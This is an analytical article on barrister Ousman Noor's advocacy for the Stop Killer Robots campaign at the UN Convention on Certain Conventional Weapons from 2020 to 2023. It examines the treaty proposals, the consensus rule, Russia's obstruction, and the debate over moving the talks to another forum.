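# Ousman Noor's Advocacy at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

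## What are the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and what was Noor's part in them?

Ousman Noor is a human rights barrister who represented the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at United Nations talks in Geneva from September 2020 to October 2023. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets from sensor data without further human intervention. UN documents often add "lethal" to the name. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Noor's job was to persuade the states in that treaty to negotiate binding rules. Those negotiations had not begun when he left, and by then he regarded the forum as a failure.

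### The convention and its meetings

The CCW consists of a framework convention and five protocols. The convention covers general matters, such as how states join and expand the treaty. The protocols contain the bans and restrictions, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States adopted the convention on 10 October 1980 and it entered into force in 1983, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). By July 2023 it had 126 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for states that have joined. A party must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can add others later.

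Autonomous weapons came to this forum because the parties can write new protocols. An encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which UNODA gives as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out the procedure. Any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General passes the proposal to all parties and asks whether they want a conference on it. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agree, he convenes one and invites every state, party or not. The conference may agree on a protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it and binds only those that consent. A Review Conference can also consider a proposed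 protocol directly.

The CCW requires only a majority to call a conference on a new protocol, and Article 8 does not mention unanimity. In practice the parties work by consensus, so nothing passes if any party objects. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, complained that this gives every state a veto. Ray Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has taken part in the talks as a member of the campaign, but the procedural point is not in dispute. Noor made it more mildly in a 2023 interview with RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law, when he said that progress had been difficult because every state had to agree on the outcome.

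The parties meet every year. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, which examines how the whole treaty is working and sets the direction for the next cycle; the sixth took place in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, works under these meetings and has handled autonomous weapons since 2017. Despite its name, it consists of government delegations, and any party can attend. The parties created the group at their fifth Review Conference, where they gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and told it to report to that year's meeting of the parties, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group still reports to the parties; in a United Nations transcript of a 2026 session, the chair reminds delegates that the parties had told the group to report to the seventh Review Conference.

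A group's mandate is what the parties instruct it to do. In 2016 they asked for meetings and a report on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", not a treaty. A group with that sort of mandate can compare definitions, agree on principles and even sketch what a treaty might contain, but it isn't negotiating a text that states would sign. For that, the parties must adopt a negotiating mandate, which any single party can block. This is why delegations argue for days over one verb. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the Review Conference of November 2026, Russia would not accept "negotiate" and the parties settled on "elaborate".

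A single party can also hold up a meeting before substantive talks begin by refusing to agree to its agenda or rules. Delegates then usually switch to informal mode, in which they keep talking outside the official session, without streaming or recording and often without interpretation. The GGE did this in March 2022, after Russia had blocked its opening for two days. According to Stop Killer Robots, the campaign asked to keep the live stream running and the chair supported the request, but Russia refused. Campaigners in Geneva could still sit in the room while everyone else lost access, and Acheson's report on the last three days of that session relies on second-hand accounts. There is therefore less outside evidence about informal sessions than about formal ones.

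### The talks from 2014 to 2019

States had met on autonomous weapons eight times before Noor arrived. The first three meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal gatherings of experts, and the chairs reported on them under their own responsibility. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017, and in 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign in those years and spoke for it at the meetings. Her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2018) described a shared effort by states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaigners. But in a statement of the same name in March 2019, she told the 90 or so states present that a small group among them had limited the ambition of the majority. She reported a growing worry that military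 powers were using the talks to placate civil society, and said that the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating". Noor took the job some eighteen months later, so the disillusion that people associate with him had begun before he arrived.

### The campaign and what an observer can do

Non-governmental organisations formed the Stop Killer Robots campaign in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013, according to its *About Us* page. A steering committee of member organisations leads it. Its central demand is meaningful human control, which means that people should understand a weapon, and limit its targets, area and duration, well enough to answer for its effects. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until March 2021. The staff then took on more of the leadership, guided by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and policy, according to Wareham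 in the campaign's *Annual Report 2020* (2022).

At the CCW the campaign is an observer. Its representatives can speak when the chair calls on them, comment on drafts, hold events alongside the sessions and lobby delegations. Only parties can propose a protocol or block a decision. At the 2016 Review Conference, eleven organisations registered under the campaign's name, and six of them spoke in the opening exchange of views. In March 2022 the campaign criticised a proposal by the United States and five other countries for voluntary "good practices" while delegations were still giving their first reactions to it.

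Even these rights depend on the parties' goodwill. They rest on Chapter 10 of the CCW's rules of procedure, and *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an attempt to narrow them. Russia called the chapter vague and wanted to limit each organisation to one informal statement, made after states had finished all substantive discussion and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria replied that the chapter was plainly meant to let observers take an active part, and that states could already raise points of order against speakers who strayed. Around a dozen delegations rejected Russia's proposal. Russia would not confirm the rules without it, so the whole annual meeting was held in informal mode.

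### Noor's career

Noor came to disarmament from immigration law. He practised in London for about ten years and has a master's degree in social anthropology from Oxford. He founded the Habeas Corpus Project, a charity that represented people in immigration detention free of charge. It helped more than 250 of them between 2015 and 2017, according to the Bar Council's *Immigration detention barrister wins unlawful detention claim acting pro bono*. One client came to the project after legal aid providers turned him down. The High Court at first dismissed his claim as "totally without merit". Noor pursued it, and the court eventually found that the government had detained the man unlawfully for eight months and owed him damages.

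The charity ran out of money, stopped operating as a regulated law firm in December 2016 and closed in August 2017, as Noor explained in Legal Futures' *Asylum and detention specialist sets up BSB firm and law student project* (2017). He then opened a paid practice and taught one day a week at SOAS, part of the University of London, where his students helped detainees apply for exceptional legal aid. He said the forms were so complicated that "you need a lawyer to get a lawyer".

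None of this was arms control, and the campaign had not insisted on it. In its *Job Announcement* (2020), Stop Killer Robots asked for eight years of relevant experience and listed disarmament campaigning as one of several possible backgrounds. The post, Government Relations Manager, was new. Its holder would seek out diplomats in Geneva and New York, represent the campaign at meetings "as directed by the Coordinator", help to plan strategy, and draft briefings, letters and policy content for the website. The campaign had already settled on what it wanted, a treaty banning weapons that would take the use of force out of meaningful human control.

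Those terms matter for working out what Noor himself thought. When he spoke at the GGE, he delivered the campaign's position and answered to a coordinator for it. Drafting was part of the job, so he may also have written some of the campaign's unsigned texts from these years. There is no reliable way to tell which, so only what he signed or delivered can be attributed to him.

On 27 October 2023, days before a UN General Assembly vote on a resolution about autonomous weapons, the campaign gave Noor notice of termination. Noor says it dismissed him for sending diplomats a personal video message about Gaza, and he quotes the notice as citing "personal communications to key organisational stakeholders on a sensitive political issue". The campaign publicly denied dismissing anyone for expressing views on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. These accounts could both be true, because the campaign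 could have dismissed him for contacting diplomats about the issue rather than for his views on it. The main published account is Poulson (2023), *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager*, in which Jack Poulson discloses that he runs an organisation that has been a member of the campaign. Noor appealed that November, and neither side appears to have published an outcome.

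### The statement of September 2020

Noor first spoke at the GGE on 21 September 2020, the month he started work. The PDF of his speech is dated 2019, but this must be a mistake, because he spoke of 2020 as the current year, discussed the pandemic, and referred to August 2019 as the group's last meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020), a campaign post from the same month, confirms that the session ran from 21 to 25 September 2020.

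Distancing rules limited each delegation to one person in the meeting room, and the CCW let people take part online for the first time. Russia had opposed virtual sessions and suggested waiting until 2021. The campaign did not expect any decisions. Delegates were to focus on a paper of "commonalities", points of agreement that the chair had drawn from the written submissions of more than thirty countries.

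In *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Noor (2020) called for a treaty or protocol, legally binding on the states that join it. It would outlaw fully autonomous weapons and keep any use of force under meaningful human control. He described such an agreement as "now widely regarded as the only effective way" to deal with the problem, but did not say how many states agreed.

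The figures Noor did give were for the campaign, which he said had grown since August 2019 from 113 organisations in 57 countries to 165 in 65, a rise of nearly half in a year. The later figure is close to others from the time. The June 2020 job announcement gave more than 160 organisations in 64 countries, and Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020) gave over 165 in 65. Amnesty is a member of the coalition, though, so its figure repeats the coalition's own count and is not an independent check. The growth shows that more organisations cared about the issue, but it matters less to the talks than Noor suggested, because under the consensus rule a single state can block a decision however many organisations support it.

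Noor found stronger support in the states' own submissions. He told delegates that the campaign had read all of them, including some that were not on the UN website, and urged governments to publish those too. He reported that many states saw a clear need for a binding instrument, while several still wanted to determine whether existing humanitarian law was enough. Almost all drew attention to the guiding principle on human-machine interaction, which he took as a solid basis for collective action. That reading is generous, since a state can agree that human-machine interaction matters and still not want a treaty on it.

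Noor also made an economic argument to the many CCW states that were investing heavily in civilian robotics. He warned that without rules on autonomous weapons, they risked a public backlash against robotics and the loss of their competitive edge.

Noor urged states to achieve "measurable progress" by the Review Conference of December 2021, fifteen months away, and said that failing to produce an appropriate regulatory response by then "would not bode well for the CCW's future". This was gentler than Wareham's warning the year before and than the campaign's unsigned post that month, which demanded that states launch treaty negotiations by that conference at the latest.

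## What did Noor want states to negotiate, and why did they not agree to start?

Noor described the treaty most fully in his 2023 interview with RSIL, and by then it was narrower than his first demand. In 2020 he had asked for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". In the interview he said that the campaign did not want to prohibit every autonomous weapon, and that armed forces had used some lawfully for decades. The treaty would ban systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control and systems that target people directly, and it would regulate the rest.

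Noor's broad definition covered any weapon that applies force when sensor data match a target profile set in advance. He also dropped the word "lethal", because a weapon that does not kill can still be illegal. His definition covers much existing equipment, so a lot would depend on the regulations. Noor wanted operators to be able to deactivate a system and to have enough training to know what would trigger it. To judge whether people really control a system, he would look at how predictable, explainable, reliable and traceable it is, but he did not say how much of each is enough.

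Noor's proposals were the policy of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, reported that the campaign lobbied that December for the same two bans and the same duties, along with a general obligation to keep force under meaningful human control. The campaign's unsigned paper *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also called for the rules to cover development, production and transfer, and to address policing and border control as well as war.

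### The Phalanx example

Noor used the Phalanx to explain the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The Phalanx is a gun that defends ships by selecting and shooting at incoming missiles within seconds, without human intervention. He said the campaign had no problem with it because it fires at missiles, generally over open water and away from civilians. It also operates for a fixed time and within a limited range, and a trained person supervises it.

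He then described the opposite case: a weapon with no limits on its targets, running time or scale of force, deployed among civilians. His criteria suggest how each condition would count, though he did not change them one at a time. If the gun fired at people instead of missiles, it would fall under the ban on targeting people, however well trained the supervisor. The other conditions concern control. In a port city, even an expert supervisor could not be confident about who was in the line of fire. If the crew left the gun on for months, whoever activated it could not foresee what would come within range. An untrained supervisor would not know which objects trigger it.

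Noor said only that the unlimited weapon was "probably" not under meaningful human control, so the example settles the clear cases but leaves open how many conditions have to fail before a weapon counts as outside that control. It also blurs the line between the ban and the regulations. A Phalanx left running in a city is the same machine as the one at sea, so people *can* use it with meaningful human control and, in the city, have failed to. Strictly, limits on place and duration should rule out that use, and the ban should apply to machines that no such limits would bring under control. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether to classify machines or uses. Most delegations preferred to classify uses, according to Bruun (2022), in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, an account of the 2021 talks from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research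 institute.

### Would machines fight more humanely?

The interviewer quoted Christof Heyns, whose 2013 report as a UN special rapporteur opened the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons. Heyns observed that these weapons would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and would not deliberately make civilians suffer unless someone programmed them to. Noor replied that machines do not make decisions. He said that people build and program them, so malicious people could use them to do more harm. For example, someone could set a weapon to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity or age in a particular place.

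That is a good answer to the idea that machines would clean up war. It doesn't deal with the more modest point that a frightened soldier may shoot a civilian whom a machine would have spared. Noor's examples involve people who intend a massacre, and Heyns had already set that case aside with his "unless". (Heyns was no salesman for the weapons, either. The campaign cites his report for its ethical and human rights concerns.)

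Noor made a stronger argument when he said that letting a machine kill people on the basis of their biodata degrades human dignity. This argument doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, though a government that cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths has little reason to accept it. Human Rights Watch (2021), in a briefing paper before the Review Conference, relied more on the limits of the technology, so its argument gets weaker as the technology improves. It said that soldiers have to recognise surrender from tone of voice or body language, and that nobody can program a robot for every situation.

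The interviewer also suggested that a ban came too late, because armed forces had already used such weapons, including a Turkish-made drone in Libya. Noor agreed that autonomous weapons were not new and cited the Phalanx as an example. This did not undermine his proposed treaty, since he wanted to ban only some autonomous weapons. But he also warned that once states permitted the dangerous kinds and mass production began, it would be very hard to get rid of them. The more widely those kinds have already spread, the more his treaty would depend on states giving up weapons they already have, and he did not say how states would verify that this had happened.

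### Existing law and voluntary rules

The United States and its partners argued that humanitarian law already forbids the worst of these weapons, so states need to apply it well, not add to it. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set out this approach in their proposal for the March 2022 session, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. They affirmed that nobody may use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They added good practices such as legal reviews, realistic testing and operator training, which states would implement "as appropriate".

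Noor told RSIL that without prohibitions there would be "no red line". This overstates the case against the six states, because their paper contains a red line that the treaty's supporters also accepted. In the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), ten states that wanted a treaty described weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as "de facto already prohibited". Noor's proposed ban on uncontrollable systems would therefore add to existing law only where meaningful human control requires more than humanitarian law does.

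Noor's proposed ban on targeting people would be new, since humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants. It was also harder to win support for. Bruun reports that when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pressed for such a limit in 2021, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that it was not legally feasible. None of the three was a firm opponent of regulation, and Switzerland later delivered a joint statement for 23 states that wanted new rules and limits.

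A better argument for a treaty is that governments disagree about what existing law requires. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that humanitarian law requires value judgements that people cannot hand to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could improve compliance. Voluntary good practices would leave each side with its own reading. The campaign made this point in March 2022 when it warned that national policies would create different standards around the world. Human Rights Watch took the dispute over whether the law is adequate as evidence of confusion about it. That doesn't quite follow, because two governments can read a law identically and still disagree about whether it is enough.

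Still, a treaty binds only the states that join it. The campaign answered that weapons treaties also change the behaviour of states outside them. Human Rights Watch cited the United States, which never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but had launched only one cluster munition strike since. Russia has not joined the ban either, and Acheson noted in March 2022 that it was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. Noor and his colleagues gave good reasons to think voluntary rules too weak. But they offered much less evidence that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain those powers, so they did not refute the American position on that point.

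When the United States issued a non-binding political declaration on military AI in February 2023, Noor called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and worse than American policy at the UN, as Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon's directive 'the most backwards position'* (2023) reported. He evidently thought the non-binding proposal he had opposed in Geneva was better.

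### The attempt to win a mandate in 2021

The GGE met for twenty days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the Review Conference in December. Supporters of a treaty had reason for hope, as the ICRC had endorsed binding rules in May. During the August session, a group of states working on a joint call for a treaty grew from five to ten, and it reached thirteen by the end of the year. Stop Killer Robots declared in an unsigned article, *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021), that a majority of parties now agreed on the substance and form of the rules. The campaign called the Review Conference a "final chance" for the CCW and promised to support a treaty elsewhere if the conference failed.

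Bruun confirms that support was growing for a framework of prohibitions and regulations, but delegations could not agree on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. Most wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept the term out of the agreed text.

The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, tried to move in stages. His November draft report proposed a political declaration to record the progress so far and a new group with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", as the campaign quoted it. The draft did not say that the instrument had to be legally binding. Pecsteen asked delegations to accept this "constructive ambiguity", but opponents noticed that the wording left room for a binding instrument. The United States said that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome. It also considered the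 declaration premature, as did India and Turkey. Russia rejected the chair's plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

On 8 December, the last day, the substantive content was removed from the report. The chair reissued that content as his own summary, which carries less weight, and the group made no recommendation on a future mandate. Stop Killer Robots blamed a small group of states, "including the US, UK, India and Russia", in another unsigned article, *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

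The Review Conference opened five days later, and delegations worked out a compromise behind closed doors. Under the final wording, recorded in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols" among other options. It would meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. The reference to protocols let supporters of a treaty keep proposing one, but the mandate did not oblige anyone to negotiate it. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the following year, Boulanin judged that the text mostly renewed the old mandate, which is close to what Russia had asked for.

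Austria said that the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on this issue (Acheson, 2021, *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*). The American delegation answered that disappointment was not failure, and that multilateralism meant continuing to work until everyone agreed. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in a closing statement that they would consider another forum (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

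*Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* (2021), published by the Stop Killer Robots campaign under Isabelle Jones's name, blames the outcome on a minority "including the US and Russia". Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the campaign, held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Unlike the campaign, it named Israel, and it left out Britain, which the campaign had blamed eleven days earlier for the failure of the experts' report. Boulanin singled out Russia, India and Cuba for the report's failure and did not mention the United States by name.

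Every list of states that blocked negotiations includes Russia. Whether the United States belongs there depends on what counts as blocking. It opposed a negotiating mandate and instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support. Russia opposed nearly everything. A campaign that wanted a treaty had reason to list the two countries together, although their positions differed.

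### The proposals of March 2022

Under the new mandate, states brought written proposals to the March 2022 session and discussed them informally after Russia had held up the opening. In *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), a Stop Killer Robots report he signed, Noor saw considerable overlap in how the proposals described autonomy, recognised ethics and limited time, place and targets. The important difference, he wrote, was that the American-led group wanted non-binding principles, while "10 states" wanted a binding instrument. He listed twelve states, but the official document has ten sponsors and does not include Ecuador or Peru.

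The texts support Noor's point about limits. The six states wrote that measures to reduce risk "can include" controls on the types of target and on the duration and geographical scope of an operation, as well as self-destruct mechanisms. The ten states' roadmap has almost the same list, introduced with "may include". These are much the same conditions that made the Phalanx acceptable to Noor. At this stage, even the supporters of a treaty had written them as options.

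There was less overlap on ethics. The six states mentioned ethical perspectives and independent ethics reviews, but many delegations complained that ethics was missing from the six states' paper, according to second-hand accounts that Acheson collected.

The states also disagreed about substance, which Noor's summary omits. The six states wrote that their good practices were particularly relevant where an operator relies on a weapon to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activating it. The ten states borrowed this description almost word for word and declared such weapons "by definition outside the scope of meaningful human control". The six were therefore proposing ways to manage weapons that the ten considered uncontrollable. Read literally, the roadmap's description might even include the Phalanx, whose crew does not identify each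 missile in advance, unless "lethal force" means force against people.

The roadmap's final step was to recommend a mandate for open-ended negotiations on a binding instrument. The American delegation maintained that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the limits before choosing the kind of document. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* (2022), the delegation also called its own paper the most "progressive" on offer because states could adopt it in 2022, and France supported it. The Philippines objected that the roadmap also included work for 2022. Spain suggested putting parts of the American-led paper into a protocol. This was a plausible compromise on content, but a protocol would still have needed the mandate that the opponents refused. In a later article for Stop Killer Robots, Noor reported that Russia, India and Israel had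 made clear they would not negotiate a legal instrument.

### How many states wanted a treaty?

The campaign backed its demand with a running count of supportive states, but the basis of the count changed. By July 2023 Stop Killer Robots (2023) was relying on Automated Decision Research, a website that tracks states' positions.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 68 | States calling for a legal instrument at the UN, with no further definition |
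| March 2022 | 70 | CCW parties that wanted to negotiate a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, from individual and joint statements |
| June 2022 | At least 70 | States that had called for negotiations at the CCW, alone or through a group; non-parties excluded |
| 2023, Noor's interview | 91 | States calling for a binding instrument |
| July 2023 | 90 | States that had declared support for a binding instrument |

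Stop Killer Robots also cites a joint statement that 70 states supported at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2022. That count is unrelated to the figure of 70 CCW parties.

These totals depend heavily on whether they include group statements. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch named only 40 countries that had individually called for new law, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. "Dozens more" had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. The rise to 90 may also partly reflect broader counting, since the June 2022 figure excluded states that had not joined the CCW and the campaign stated no such limit in 2023.

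The 70 states that endorsed the group statement were more than half of the treaty's 125 parties at the time, in principle enough to call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8. But endorsing a statement is much easier for a government than signing a request for a conference against the wishes of Russia and the United States, so some of the 70 might not have signed.

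## Why did Noor conclude that the consensus rule had made the forum fail?

In July 2022, after the GGE's last meeting of the year, Noor wrote that the CCW was "a failed forum" and that progress there was impossible. In March he had told readers of Stop Killer Robots only that the subject needed a separate process with different rules of procedure. He signed the July article too, Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), and its argument comes down to four claims:

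1. Under the consensus rule, one state's objection stops any decision.
2. A few states will always object to binding rules.
3. States that want such rules therefore have to negotiate them in another forum.
4. States that keep insisting on the CCW are "complicit in the deadlock".

The evidence comes mostly from the conduct of four meetings between March 2022 and May 2023. The best check on Noor's accounts is the reporting of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of Acheson's organisation, though it is not neutral because that organisation belongs to the campaign. SIPRI's yearbook is more detached but gives less detail.

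### Four meetings

The two days that Russia blocked in March 2022 were a fifth of the group's meeting time for the year. Acheson and SIPRI's Boulanin both support Noor's account of this. But Boulanin adds that the normal rules don't apply to informal meetings, so delegations could discuss the written proposals once the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, switched to informal mode, while the Russians mostly kept quiet. Acheson (2022) noted in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that Damico also held three informal online meetings in April and June. The group lost time and a public record because of the consensus rule, but it was still able to discuss the proposals.

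The July session opened formally. For four days, Noor wrote, virtually all states worked constructively on Damico's draft report, which contained limits on developing and using autonomous weapons. They also argued about how the report should describe the March meeting. According to Acheson's *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (2022), Russia wanted the report to say that nobody had objected to the informal mode, although almost everyone had spent two days objecting to it. The American delegation suggested explaining that Russia had blocked the agenda, but Russia objected.

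On the last day, Friday 29 July, Damico consulted delegations privately. According to Noor, Damico returned at 17:15, less than an hour before the formal end, with a new draft that no longer included the sections on prohibitions and regulations. The meeting moved to a room without streaming, recording or interpreters, and Russia demanded that civil society leave. Noor names thirteen states that opposed the demand, including the United States, and Damico refused it. Russia then blocked every amendment, even grammatical corrections. At 22:00 all the states accepted the text.

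Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) gives the same sequence of events: a stripped draft after 17:00, a change of room, Russia's demand and the chair's refusal. Acheson lists eleven states that defended the campaigners, and Noor lists the same eleven in the same order, after Chile and Mexico. One may have worked from the other's notes, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Noor also left out India's support for Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the two states had interrupted a campaigner who was commenting on the draft the previous day, and argued that civil society could not comment on a text that states were debating. Damico let the campaigner continue.

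The group had not settled how long it would meet in 2023, so the parties discussed this at their annual meeting in November. Noor described the result in another signed article, Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022). Formal time ran out at 6pm on Friday 18 November (he mistakenly wrote "18th December"), when preferences still ranged from ten to twenty days. The parties changed rooms, Russia again told the chair to remove civil society, and other states again objected. This time the chair, a Polish ambassador, agreed to Russia's demand. Several hours later the parties agreed on ten days, which Russia had wanted from the start.

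Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, confirms that Russia got its ten days although the majority preferred twenty, and the UN (2023) also recorded ten. Acheson says only that Russia had repeatedly kept civil society out of informal meetings that used to be open, and does not describe the removal, so the details of that evening come from Noor's account alone.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's article on the May 2023 session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), has no byline, so it cannot be attributed to Noor. It describes the most closed of the four meetings. Civil society and the ICRC could not comment on the report, and Russia interrupted the European Union several times until the EU had to give up speaking. From Thursday evening the chair worked on the text with a select group of states. He reopened the formal session at 5.50pm on Friday,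 ten minutes before its end. When the talks became informal again, he ruled at Russia's request that the observers had to leave, and the states continued until 1am, by which time they had adopted a report.

Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, mentions only that delegations were still negotiating late on Friday night. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) supports both the finish in the early hours and the ejection of campaigners, along with observer states and international organisations. The campaign wrote that militarised states had used the private sessions to strip content from the draft. That is likely, given the positions those states took in public, but campaigners were not in the room and could not see who deleted what.

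Russia continued after Noor had left, arguing in November 2023 that observers should speak only in informal mode, according to Varella and Acheson (2023) in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*.

### Russia's reasons

In March 2022 Russia asked for the meeting to be postponed, saying that it discriminated against Russia because Western sanctions prevented some Russian experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. Germany replied that the journey was less convenient but not impossible, and Switzerland said that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Britain said that pandemic rules had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference three months earlier, and that those states had not held up the conference.

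Russia argued that civil society could not attend the late sittings because they were informal and so not open to observers. Acheson answered that campaigners had been present when the group negotiated its final reports in 2018 and 2019, also late and without interpreters.

Russia's reasons for opposing new rules deserve more attention. It said in 2024, as Varella reported, that existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and does not need adapting to them. Its working paper of July 2022 took the same line. Boulanin groups that paper with the American-led and British proposals, because all three start from the premise that humanitarian law is enough. Russia also saw advantages in the weapons. Noor quotes its delegation calling them "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings", and Human Rights Watch reports that India and the United States joined it in arguing that they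 could reduce civilian casualties. (Cuba, which often echoed Russia on procedure, answered that a tendency to panic may be a good thing in a human being.)

A government that believes all this can oppose a treaty in good faith, but it is much harder to find a good-faith reason for refusing to correct the grammar.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Noor was right that one objection is enough to block a text, but every party can object. The states that wanted prohibitions could have refused the thin reports of July 2022 and May 2023, but they accepted both. Noor explained that in July 2022 they had to choose between a text with no substance and no text.

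Article 36 noted that failing to agree on anything in 2023 would have made a rival process more likely, and suspected that this was why Russia, China, India and the United States had accepted a little substance. If so, the majority's best leverage was to refuse weak reports, and it never used it. The consensus rule doesn't explain why so many governments accepted bad reports, though it does explain why the group couldn't adopt a good one.

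Noor's July article bases its prediction that some states will always object almost entirely on Russia. Boulanin found that Cuba and, to some extent, India were also critical of most of the draft, and Human Rights Watch had blamed Israel and the United States as well as Russia for the failure in 2021. The United States defended the campaigners' place in the room and accepted that voluntary good practices were compatible with a two-tier approach of bans and regulations, but it would not commit to making the rules binding. Acheson accused Russia and the United States of stalling "through different tactics".

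Noor understated his case by concentrating on Russia, because a forum with several objectors is harder to rescue than a forum with one. His forecast has held so far: Russia still refused a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The problem extends to other weapons. Russia and Cuba blocked informal consultations on incendiary weapons in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. Acheson pointed out that the United States and Pakistan use consensus in the same way at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, which has not agreed on a programme of work since 1996.

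### Keeping the military powers in the room

Whether progress needs another forum depends on how much a treaty could achieve without the main military powers. Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps those powers in the talks. In November 2024, fourteen delegations, including China, France, India, Israel, Britain and the United States, called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum. Brazil agreed that the participation of all major stakeholders was an advantage, but said that it was not an absolute value and should not excuse indefinite delay. The defence is a serious one because a rule that Russia, China and the United States had all accepted would do far more than a rule they ignored, and they are unlikely to accept one that other countries wrote without them.

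These states could avoid obligations without a veto, though. Russia could let others negotiate a protocol and never join it. The veto also lets Russia stop other countries from agreeing in the CCW on a standard that might later embarrass it.

Campaigners answer the defence of consensus by pointing to the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Human Rights Watch argues that in both cases governments grew frustrated with a consensus forum and started their own process outside the UN. They began from a shared aim, set deadlines, decided by vote and included campaigners and survivors in the talks. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty came about in a similar way through the General Assembly. Acheson adds that most disarmament treaties came from governments worried about human suffering, not from the makers of the weapons.

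These precedents show that states can write a strong treaty quickly without the military powers, but they are weaker evidence that members will stay in it under pressure. In March 2026 ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, which is not a member. Defenders of consensus would expect fear of an armed outsider to undermine such a treaty. They can also point to the CCW's success with blinding lasers in 1995, though the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

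Noor's charge of complicity is the hardest to sustain. It is strongest against European governments that said they wanted action. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) singles out Norway, the Netherlands and Germany. In July, they and four other states had circulated a paper urging the chair to describe the CCW as the only place to address autonomous weapons. The United States did not support the proposal, which took up half a day. All three governments had made political commitments at home to act on these weapons, so Article 36 could fairly complain that their diplomats were frustrating their own governments' policy.

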